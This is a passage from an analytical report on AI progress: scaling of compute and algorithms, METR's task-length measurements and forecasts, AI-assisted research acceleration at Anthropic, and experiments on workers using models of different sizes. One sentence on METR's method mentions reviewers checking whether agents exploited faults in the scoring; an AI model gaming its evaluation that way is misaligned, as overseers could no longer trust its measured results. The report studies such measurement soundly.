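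The slope also determines how much of the growth in capability is attributed to better methods. To estimate algorithmic progress, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* subtracts the effect of compute from each model's capability and measures how fast the rest has grown. The central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 6-fold a year, with a range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. The slopes of the first two Llama families give 5-fold and 4-fold. The flatter slope of Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, because any growth that compute doesn't explain counts as progress in methods. The researchers couldn't explain why that slope is so flat.

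Mertens and colleagues found that shared methods improved 7.5-fold between their first and last periods, or about 3.5-fold a year. In their main regression, all of that gain came between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third. Progress in methods is unlikely to have stopped in mid-2024, so the estimate may partly reflect changes in the kinds of models people released.

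Methods can matter a lot. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, scored 42% with about 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. A version of GPT-4 from June 2023 scored 33% with an estimated twenty times as much. But newer models aren't always more efficient. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares three families of models on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. According to the post, Gopher, from 2021, matched two families from 2023 with less than a tenth of the compute, without distillation or machine-written training text.

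Like Gundlach and colleagues, Sanderson and colleagues argue that some methods help mainly in large models. They trained small language models at two sizes. Combining methods that help at any scale improved performance as much as using up to 3.5 times the compute. The scale-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. They count the Transformer and the mixture of experts among these scale-dependent methods, and estimate from published results that the Transformer improved performance as much as using 20 to 50 times the compute.

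### Rich and poor developers

If methods spread and chips get cheaper, a developer on a fixed budget also improves every year. Fogelson and colleagues show that whether it ever catches up with a rival that keeps raising its spending depends on the measure of performance. On any bounded measure, such as a test score, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing because both developers approach the same ceiling. The gap persists on most unbounded measures. If a measure grows smoothly without limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute. A scale that adds equal points for each tenfold increase in compute grows much faster than that, so the gap doesn't close.

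Suppose two developers both start with a test score of 5%. The poorer one's effective compute grows tenfold a year and the richer one's grows a hundredfold, rates chosen for easy arithmetic. The test scores below follow the accuracy formula. Once the error is small, it halves with every 90-fold increase in effective compute. The last column uses an unbounded scale that adds 10 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute.

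| Year | Poorer developer's test score | Richer developer's test score | Gap in test score | Gap on the unbounded scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 22.9% | 48.4% | 25.5 | 20 |
| 4 | 48.4% | 83.9% | 35.5 | 40 |
| 8 | 83.9% | 99.0% | 15.1 | 80 |
| 12 | 95.8% | 99.9% | 4.1 | 120 |

In year 12, the gap in test scores has almost closed, but the poorer developer's model makes about 70 times as many mistakes. That difference may not matter to a buyer who checks every answer, but it will matter a great deal to one who wants to run thousands of steps without supervision. The length of task a model can finish is one of the unbounded measures that Fogelson and colleagues discuss.

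They point out that gaps on bounded measures can widen for years before they close, as in the table. Some rewards also go only to the best performer, however small its lead. Their argument assumes that improvements in methods reach everyone, but the company-specific advantages that Mertens and colleagues found would slow the poorer developer down.

Evidence on actual gaps is limited. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. But not all open-weight developers are poor, and a few months of data can't show whether the gap will close.

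### Reasoning models and the dispute over scaling

The 809 models include no reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten such models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute used per answer. With these ten included, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

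Reasoning models have since taken the top scores. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first of them appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scores 137.6, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released a month earlier, scores 141.5. GPT-5 scores 150, though Epoch AI thinks it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

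Critics of scaling can point to this as a case where the model with less training compute was clearly better. Growth in training compute also can't fully explain the pace of improvement. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, yet Epoch AI finds that the yearly gain in ECI nearly doubled after April 2024, from about 8 points to 15. Epoch AI notes that this change roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

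Defenders of scaling reply that reasoning is another way of using compute. The ECI partly supports them, because Epoch AI takes each model's best result across its effort settings, so a high score may reflect a lot of computation per answer. *GATE* claims more broadly that few factors predict AI progress as well as compute does, once compute is adjusted for better software. But that adjustment is usually estimated from performance itself, which partly explains why effective compute fits past performance so closely. Forecasting requires an independent estimate of how fast methods will improve, and existing estimates differ widely.

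When Epoch AI launched the ECI, its staff noted that compute figures were much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Researchers therefore can't simply repeat the 809-model regression on today's frontier models.

The two sides also disagree about what would happen if compute stopped growing. Mertens and colleagues expect that frontier progress could slow significantly because it would have to rely on better methods. Sanderson and colleagues think hardware restrictions might slow progress but wouldn't stop it, because some methods work at any scale, and they cite DeepSeek-V3 as an example. They also quote DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that money had never been a problem for his company, but the ban on exports of advanced chips to China was.

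## The length of task that AI agents can finish

AI agents are language models that can run programs, read the results and try again. Because test scores can't go above 100%, METR rates agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. That length has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Compute has also grown exponentially, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that the growth rate of compute determines the growth rate of task length.

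### How METR measures a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of task that AI agents can finish. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. An agent attempts the same task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious attempts to see whether the agent exploited a fault in the scoring.

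METR next fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, using the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore four hours.

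A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems wouldn't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. METR warns that its testers come to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would often be faster.

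### The figures and their limits

METR's estimates have risen from minutes to many hours in about three years:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
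| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (May 2026) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first four rows come from METR's January update (2026). In March, METR (2026) lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20% after correcting a modelling mistake. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the figure for Opus 4.6 but doesn't take it literally. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figure for Mythos Preview and notes that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Solving one more of those 5 would raise an agent's success rate on them by 20 percentage points. The last two intervals overlap almost completely, so the table can't establish that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6.

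The human times for long tasks are also less reliable. When METR published the January update, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. METR now marks all measurements above 16 hours on this set of tasks as unreliable.

Even the speed of growth depends on the choice of tasks. In January METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models hadn't changed. The doubling time for models released since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. It remained about 196 days for the whole period since 2019, while for models released since 2024 it is 89 days.

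Some of that apparent acceleration may come from using human time as the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on METR's newer tasks, and more than two of the six doublings between it and Opus 4.5 fell below 30 minutes, where gains were easier.

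METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still did worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

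### Horizons on a laboratory's own work

METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. Success on office tasks also falls much more gradually as tasks get longer, as the ratings by experienced workers later in this report show.

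OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to these rates, using the midpoint of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. That is close to the pace METR has measured, but the horizons are much shorter than METR's.

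By the same rough calculation, the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, because the curve became flatter. Two points are too few to determine a curve, and 80% lies outside the range they cover. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also estimates about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes for Google. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview is four hours. Part of the gap comes from timing different people, since an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, but Naam argues that the gap is too large for this to explain all of it. The type of work also matters. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

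### A long task as a chain of steps

A simple model shows how small gains in reliability can produce large gains in task length. Suppose a task has n steps, each step fails with probability ε, and one failure ruins the task. The steps are independent, so the chance of finishing is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to a required success rate q and solving for n gives

n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(q) / ε,

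because ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when errors are rare. Fogelson and colleagues use this formula to explain why horizons can grow exponentially while the error on each step merely shrinks. The table gives the number of steps an agent can handle:

| Chance of failure per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 139 | 45 | 2 |
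| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

Halving the error doubles the horizon. Under the idealised scaling law in the previous section, halving the error takes about 90 times the training compute. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, the horizon would double every 2.8 years, but METR has measured a doubling about every seven months.

Larger training runs can't by themselves explain how fast the horizon has grown. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 it grew about 90-fold, or 6.5 doublings, in 2.7 years. By the idealised law, this would take about five trillion times the training compute, but frontier training compute, growing fivefold a year, rose only about 80-fold. Mertens and colleagues found more favourable slopes on real test scores, with 8 to 30 times the compute halving the odds of a wrong answer. At the same growth in compute, those slopes would still double the horizon only once every 1.3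 to 2.1 years.

Recovery from mistakes probably explains part of the difference. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, and any error it doesn't repair ruins the task. If it repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps ruin the task, and its 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693 even though it makes errors just as often. Agents can find and repair errors by testing their own code, and reinforcement learning can reward them for doing so.

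Agents can also use more compute while they work, but Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that the returns diminish sharply on METR's tasks. Extra inference compute alone is therefore unlikely to fill the gap either.

The independent-steps model only roughly describes how agents fail. If every step had the same risk of failure, an agent would succeed on some attempts and fail on others at nearly every task close to its horizon. But METR found that, among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many tasks evidently depend on a specific thing that the agent either can or can't do. More training may therefore lengthen the horizon by adding a missing skill, which the formula can't represent.

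### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues don't model the individual steps of a task. They ask how fast the horizon should grow if both training runs and research on better methods depend on compute. Their model has four quantities: Y, the 50% horizon; C, training compute; E, the compute that researchers spend on experiments; and A, the efficiency gain from better algorithms. The horizon depends on effective compute, so

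Y = F(A × C),

where F is some smooth function. Algorithms improve according to a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A increases, λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Both are greater than zero. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If this ratio rises, algorithms improve faster, which makes A larger and brings the ratio back down. With experimental compute growing steadily, growth in A settles at the rate that keeps the ratio constant:

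growth of A = (λ / β) × growth of E.

Now let γ be the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, because only the product A × C matters, so

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).

If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g, substituting for A gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ / β) × g.

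From 2019 to 2025 the horizon and compute each grew at a roughly constant rate. That requires γ to be constant too, so the horizon is a power of effective compute. Under this model, if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454, and an earlier estimate of λ / β for OpenAI is about 0.95. Multiplying 0.454 by 1 + 0.95 gives 0.89, so the horizon should grow almost as fast as compute. Their data for OpenAI roughly fit this, with horizon and compute following nearly parallel lines on a logarithmic scale.

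With γ at 0.454 and methods fixed, doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the training compute. The 90-fold rise in the horizon from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 would need about 21,000 times the effective compute. If training compute supplied a factor of 80, everything else supplied a factor of about 260, or roughly 8-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year over a longer period, with an interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Their measure leaves out inference compute, so this estimate counts gains from using more compute on each task as algorithmic progress.

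### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes in two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Training methods are nearly the same within each family, so if γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Their 30 data points spanned about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Each combination of family and test had its own starting level, but all shared one slope.

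The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after removing the different starting levels (R² = 0.906). The curves flattened somewhat among the largest models, possibly because Meta used the same training text for every size of Llama 3.1. Whitfill and colleagues think the models in METR's sample probably kept the ratio of text to parameters closer to constant. When they replaced actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, R² rose to 0.949.

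The fit is good, but the horizons it uses are weaker evidence than METR's published ones. Whitfill and colleagues inferred Qwen's horizons from ordinary test scores, and they measured Llama's on METR's tasks with less care than METR normally takes. They call the results consistent with their theory but not decisive. A constant γ is also compatible with other theories, including some in which compute contributes little to algorithmic progress. The test supports the link between training compute and horizons within a model family, but it does not examine the link between experiments and better algorithms.

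### Why one-month tasks might come in 2033

The forecast multiplies future compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. To estimate future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

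If the simple trend continues, agents would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. The slowdown in compute growth would delay this to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The delay is greater for longer tasks and higher reliability because agents have more progress left to make when the slowdown begins.

A simplified calculation shows why the delay is so long. A month of work (about 160 hours) is almost five doublings from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours. At seven months per doubling, reaching it takes a little under three years. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes 14 months and reaching a month of work takes nearly six years.

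The delay grows if returns to compute diminish as compute rises. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed γ to fall in this way, the fit to Llama and Qwen improved slightly, to an R² of 0.972, and the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. Their dates depend on one projection of OpenAI's budget, and the company could spend more or less than it planned.

### Did compute speed up in 2026?

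In the model, a lasting acceleration in horizon growth requires compute growth to accelerate too. When the doubling time falls from 196 days to 89, the growth rate slightly more than doubles. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year, it would have to grow at least 25-fold a year to match. Epoch AI's estimates show no such jump in frontier training compute.

The horizons measured in 2026 are too imprecise to show whether they are doubling faster than every seven months. If the horizon had doubled every seven months starting from Opus 4.5's, it would have reached about nine hours by May 2026. METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at at least 16 hours, but the confidence interval extended down to 8.5 hours.

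Better evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week investigation that used the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points on the Epoch index correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so faster growth in the index should mean faster growth in horizons.

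The size of the acceleration is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and a fall to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

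If the acceleration is real, training compute alone can't account for it in the model. Experimental compute might, since the model allows it to drive algorithmic progress, and METR's finding concerns training. Naam reports an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI.

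The change in training methods may also explain the recent acceleration. Epoch AI found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. Developers could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it used a small share of total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share became sizable. If so, the fast doublings since 2024 are a poor basis for long forecasts, and the slower trend since 2019 may be a better one.

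### Research that speeds itself up

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits algorithmic research and that extra researchers, human or artificial, make no difference. This assumption rules out what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more compute. They acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and cite work by Tom Davidson on whether a shortage of compute would prevent such a singularity.

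METR's findings at Anthropic challenge the assumption more directly. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration there to AI assistance, mostly with people still directing the research. It also saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would be major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion. If AI helped researchers make better use of the same experiments, progress could speed up without faster growth in compute.

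In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues accounted for human labour by giving research labour a weight of 0.67 and experimental compute a weight of 0.33. They found that halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%, if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year. AI could increase research labour much faster than hiring does. But under the same formula, with compute growing fivefold a year, permanently doubling horizon growth would require research labour to grow about 70-fold every year. A much smaller increase in labour could double horizon growth temporarily if it came suddenly.

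In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model let them work about 12 times as fast as without AI. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual workers doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

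## Experiments that gave workers models of different sizes

Workers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a METR field experiment in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools, but still believed afterwards that they had saved time. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, has run two experiments that timed workers and gave them models trained with different amounts of compute.

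Merali preregistered both experiments, publishing the design and main tests before collecting any data. The main test in each was how productivity changed with the logarithm of training compute.

### Three hundred translators

For the first experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators on the freelance websites Freelancer and Fiverr to translate from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. The planned number, given in the registration, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2024), was 336. Each translator first did a short text without help, as a measure of skill, and then five more, either with one of 13 language models or, in the control group, without help. Of the 1,800 translations, 1,500 were used in the comparison. Three experienced translators graded each one out of seven. Participants earned $10 for the whole set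 and a $2 bonus for every text with an average grade of 6 or more.

The control group took 601 seconds per text and AI users took 414, or 31% less. Among AI users, a tenfold increase in training compute saved a further 51 seconds, or 12.3% of their average time (p = 0.001). It also raised grades by 0.25 points and earnings per minute, including bonuses, by 16.1%. Merali also fitted the logarithm of time, which measures proportional savings and gives less weight to very slow translations. In that fit, a tenfold increase in compute saved about 9% of the time.

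Merali classed translators as high-skilled if they finished the unaided text in less than the median time. Ten times the compute saved these translators about 23 seconds per text and the slower half about 89 seconds. Merali reports the savings as 4.9% and 21.1%, but seems to have divided both by the same average time. The regression implies that, with AI, the fast translators averaged about four minutes per text and the slow ones about ten, so the savings come to roughly 10% and 15% of each group's own time.

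Other evidence does suggest that AI helps weaker workers more. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 1,174 adults solved a business problem with or without an AI assistant. It reports that AI narrowed the gap between people with more and less education but didn't close it, partly because the better educated used the assistant somewhat more effectively. The experiment compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't show whether larger models narrow the gap further.

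Translation also suits language models unusually well. The whole job fits in one message, the texts were a paragraph long, and a bilingual professional can quickly tell whether a sentence is right.

### Consultants, data analysts and managers

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) extended the experiment to over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They worked alone or with one of 13 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5. Most participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and about 90% of applicants failed the screening. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. In one, a manager had to choose among three steel suppliers for a construction bid. In another, an analyst had to determine whether a redesigned checkout page had increased sales. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if expert graders gave it at least 5 out of 7.

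Merali (2025) changed the study's plan after registering it. The original plan was to test 16 models with 200 to 250 people in five professions, including solicitors and software engineers.

According to the published paper, access to any model raised base earnings per minute by 81%, from $0.69 to $1.24. The $0.69 is the constant in a regression that adjusts for profession and task, so it applies to one reference task. The control group's unadjusted average was much higher, at $0.98. Without the adjustment, AI users earned $0.49 a minute more than the control group, a gain of 50%. They took about 6% less time on average, 1,499 seconds compared with 1,600, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

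Earnings per minute can rise so much more than time falls because the measure gives great weight to very fast workers. Suppose two people each take 30 minutes to do a $15 task, so they average $0.50 a minute. If one then takes 5 minutes and the other 50, their average time drops only to 27.5 minutes, but their average earnings more than triple, to $1.65 a minute.

### Newer models and larger models

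In Merali's best-known result, workers took about 8% less time for each year newer their model was (p ≈ 0.04). The regression includes the control group, about a third of the sample, and assigns it a model release date of November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The 8% estimate therefore combines the benefit of having AI at all with the benefit of having a newer model.

Counting workers without AI at month zero can create a trend where there is none. Suppose every model cuts task times by 10%, and the models came out 10, 20 and 30 months after ChatGPT. If a third of the workers had no AI, the fitted line would still show times falling by about 4% a year. So for someone who already uses AI, the gain from a year of model progress may well be smaller than 8%.

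The regression on compute avoids this problem because it covers only the 316 AI users. It is also the main test in the public registration, which doesn't mention release dates. Ten times the compute reduced task time by about 6%, but if compute had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up in about 31% of such experiments (p ≈ 0.31). The 95% confidence interval runs from 16% less time to 6% more. That range includes the savings found among translators, so the two experiments don't contradict each other, but the second one alone can't establish that larger models save time.

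### The split between compute and algorithms

To divide the credit, Merali compared the two regressions. In the regression on release dates, the logarithm of task time falls by 0.0069 a month, or 0.083 a year. Training compute grew about 6.1-fold a year over the period, which is 0.785 of a tenfold increase. Ten times the compute lowers the logarithm of time by 0.0608, so a year's growth in compute lowers it by

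0.785 × 0.0608 ≈ 0.048.

Merali attributes the remaining 0.035 to algorithmic progress, a category that also includes anything else that changed, such as users learning to work with AI. Compute accounts for 58% of the gain by these figures, but the abstract lists 56% for compute and 44% for algorithms.

This split is very uncertain because it depends on the compute estimate with the p-value of 0.31. Replacing that estimate with the one that doesn't adjust for profession and task (0.046) lowers compute's share to 44% and makes algorithms the larger factor. Across the full confidence interval, compute's share ranges from below zero to well over 100%.

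The estimates also have two opposing biases. Including the control group probably inflates the yearly total, and all of the excess is counted in the algorithms' share. As with chess programs, a regression on compute alone attributes some algorithmic progress to compute. Fitting compute and release date together, using only data from AI users, would address both biases, though 13 models may be too few to separate the effects of compute and release date.

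Merali assigned models to workers at random, so skilled workers couldn't choose the large models, and differences between the groups reflect the models they received. But developers had decided how much compute each model got, along with its data, training methods and release date, so random assignment can't separate the effect of compute from the effects of those other choices. Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varies widely even among one developer's models. With only 13 models, a few unusually efficient ones could change the slope considerably, however many workers tried them. Merali calculated the standard errors as if each worker's result were separate evidence about compute, so they probably understate the uncertainty. A cleaner design would give workers several sizes of one model family, trained in the same way.

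### Tasks that need other software

Merali classed some tasks as agentic because they required several steps with outside tools. One manager's task was to plan improvements after losing a client and draw up a schedule in a spreadsheet. An analyst had to find inflation and growth figures in a long International Monetary Fund report and calculate their correlation. The non-agentic tasks consisted of analysis and writing.

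| | Non-agentic tasks | Agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI: gain in base earnings per minute | $0.83 | $0.18 |
| Any AI: gain in earnings with bonuses, per minute | $1.58 | $0.34 |
| Any AI: gain in grade, out of 7 | 0.82 points | 0.27 points |
| Time saved per year of release date | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| The same, adjusted for workers' backgrounds | 10.5% | 9.6% |
| Time saved with ten times the compute | 5.4% | 6.5% |

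None of the gains on agentic tasks is statistically significant. The first two rows give good evidence that AI helped less on these tasks, since the two columns differ significantly, though only just. Qi and Wang cite the experiment as evidence that the gains from scaling diminish in agentic work. For time savings, however, the gap in yearly progress nearly disappears after adjusting for workers' backgrounds, and the estimated saving from extra compute is slightly larger on agentic tasks. These estimates are all too imprecise to show that scaling helps either kind of task more.

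The interface probably explains much of the smaller benefit. Participants had a text-only chat window and few tools. A model could suggest a schedule, but the worker had to build it in the spreadsheet. METR's agents, by contrast, had their own tools. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) develops a theory in which the value of AI depends on whether the steps it can do are consecutive, so that it can do them in a single run. If they are scattered among steps that people must do, a slightly better model may change very little until someone reorganises the work. Merali acknowledges that the experimental design may underestimate what current models can do, especially on agentic tasks.

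### Better models, but no better work

On the non-agentic tasks, Merali also had the same experts grade answers that models produced without a worker. The grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute (p < 0.01). The weakest models scored about 3.3 to 3.7, close to the average of 3.52 for people working alone, and the best models scored above 6.

People working with the models averaged about 4.3, whichever model they used. A tenfold increase in compute changed their score by an estimated −0.03 points (p ≈ 0.85). People using weak models therefore did better than those models did alone, but people using the strongest models did considerably worse than the models alone. Merali concludes that people can improve drafts that are only slightly better than their own work, but make excellent drafts worse, bringing them closer to their own level.

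The contrast is unlikely to be chance, because the two slopes differ by about two and a half standard errors. But assisted quality may still have risen, too slowly for an experiment with only about 13 graded submissions per model to detect. The 95% interval for the assisted slope runs from −0.33 to +0.27 points. Its upper end is about half the slope for models alone and just above the 0.25 points by which the translators improved.

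In Merali's regression on release dates, grades on non-agentic tasks rise by 0.032 points a month, which is compatible with flat quality among AI users. The regression again puts the control group at month zero, so a one-off gain from having any AI creates an upward slope. In the earlier example with three release dates, a one-off gain of 0.82 points would by itself produce a slope of 0.027.

It is less clear whether workers spoiled good drafts, because the models' own answers and the workers' submissions are separate sets of documents. Models working alone received the complete task, but a worker may have asked for an outline or pasted in half the instructions, and so never seen a draft that would have earned a 6. Participants rated their use of the model at 3.59 out of 5 on average, so some may have relied on it very little. If half of them had ignored it and the other half had submitted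 its answers unchanged, grades would have risen by about 0.26 points per tenfold increase in compute, just inside the interval. Merali monitored how participants used the models, so comparing the drafts they received with what they submitted could settle the question.

The bonus is another possible cause. A grade of 5 doubled a worker's pay and a 7 added nothing more, which could explain why few people aimed for a 7. But it doesn't explain an average of 4.3, because anyone with a draft worth a 6 could have earned an extra $15 by submitting it immediately. The translators also worked for a threshold bonus, and their grades still rose with compute.

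A more plausible explanation is that many workers couldn't tell how good the drafts were. Qi and Wang analyse this possibility with a mathematical model in which a worker divides limited effort among projects. If she judges the AI correctly, a larger AI model lets her complete more projects, and total output rises. If she underrates it, she spends too much effort on each project, and output still grows with scale but more slowly. If she overrates it, she checks too little, and over some range a larger model makes the combined results of worker and AI worse. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) derives a similar decline for AI that is unreliable but good enough to displace human effort. Merali's results look more like underrating, since people with the best models would apparently have scored higher by changing less. But both papers are theoretical, and Merali didn't measure what the workers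 believed about the AI.

Skill in using a model also varies a lot. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional materials. The model helped on average, but the size of the gain depended on how well people could draw out, filter and check its answers, and neither their university grades nor their prior knowledge predicted it. People who were poor at this gained little or did worse.

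Giving instructions by chat may be part of the difficulty. In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026), a person or a model described a page layout in words, and another model tried to reproduce it. Teams with a human reproduced the layout less accurately than teams of two models. The gap was largest for the proportions of individual elements, which are hard to put into words. People also gave their instructions piece by piece, while most models described the entire layout in their first message. A consultant who knows what a good memo looks like may have the same trouble explaining it to a chatbot, though a layout task is only indirect evidence of that.

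The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the cause is the chat window or poor prompting, better software and training could help workers get the quality that the models can already produce. If workers can't recognise good work, the firm might do better to let the model do such tasks alone and have someone more expert check the result.

### Programmers who lost a stronger model

Merali's participants did assigned tasks for strangers. A field study of programmers, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), comes closer to ordinary work, but it compares models by test score and doesn't measure their compute. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro. Hua followed 297 Fable 5 users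 before, during and after the suspension, and 8,908 programmers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

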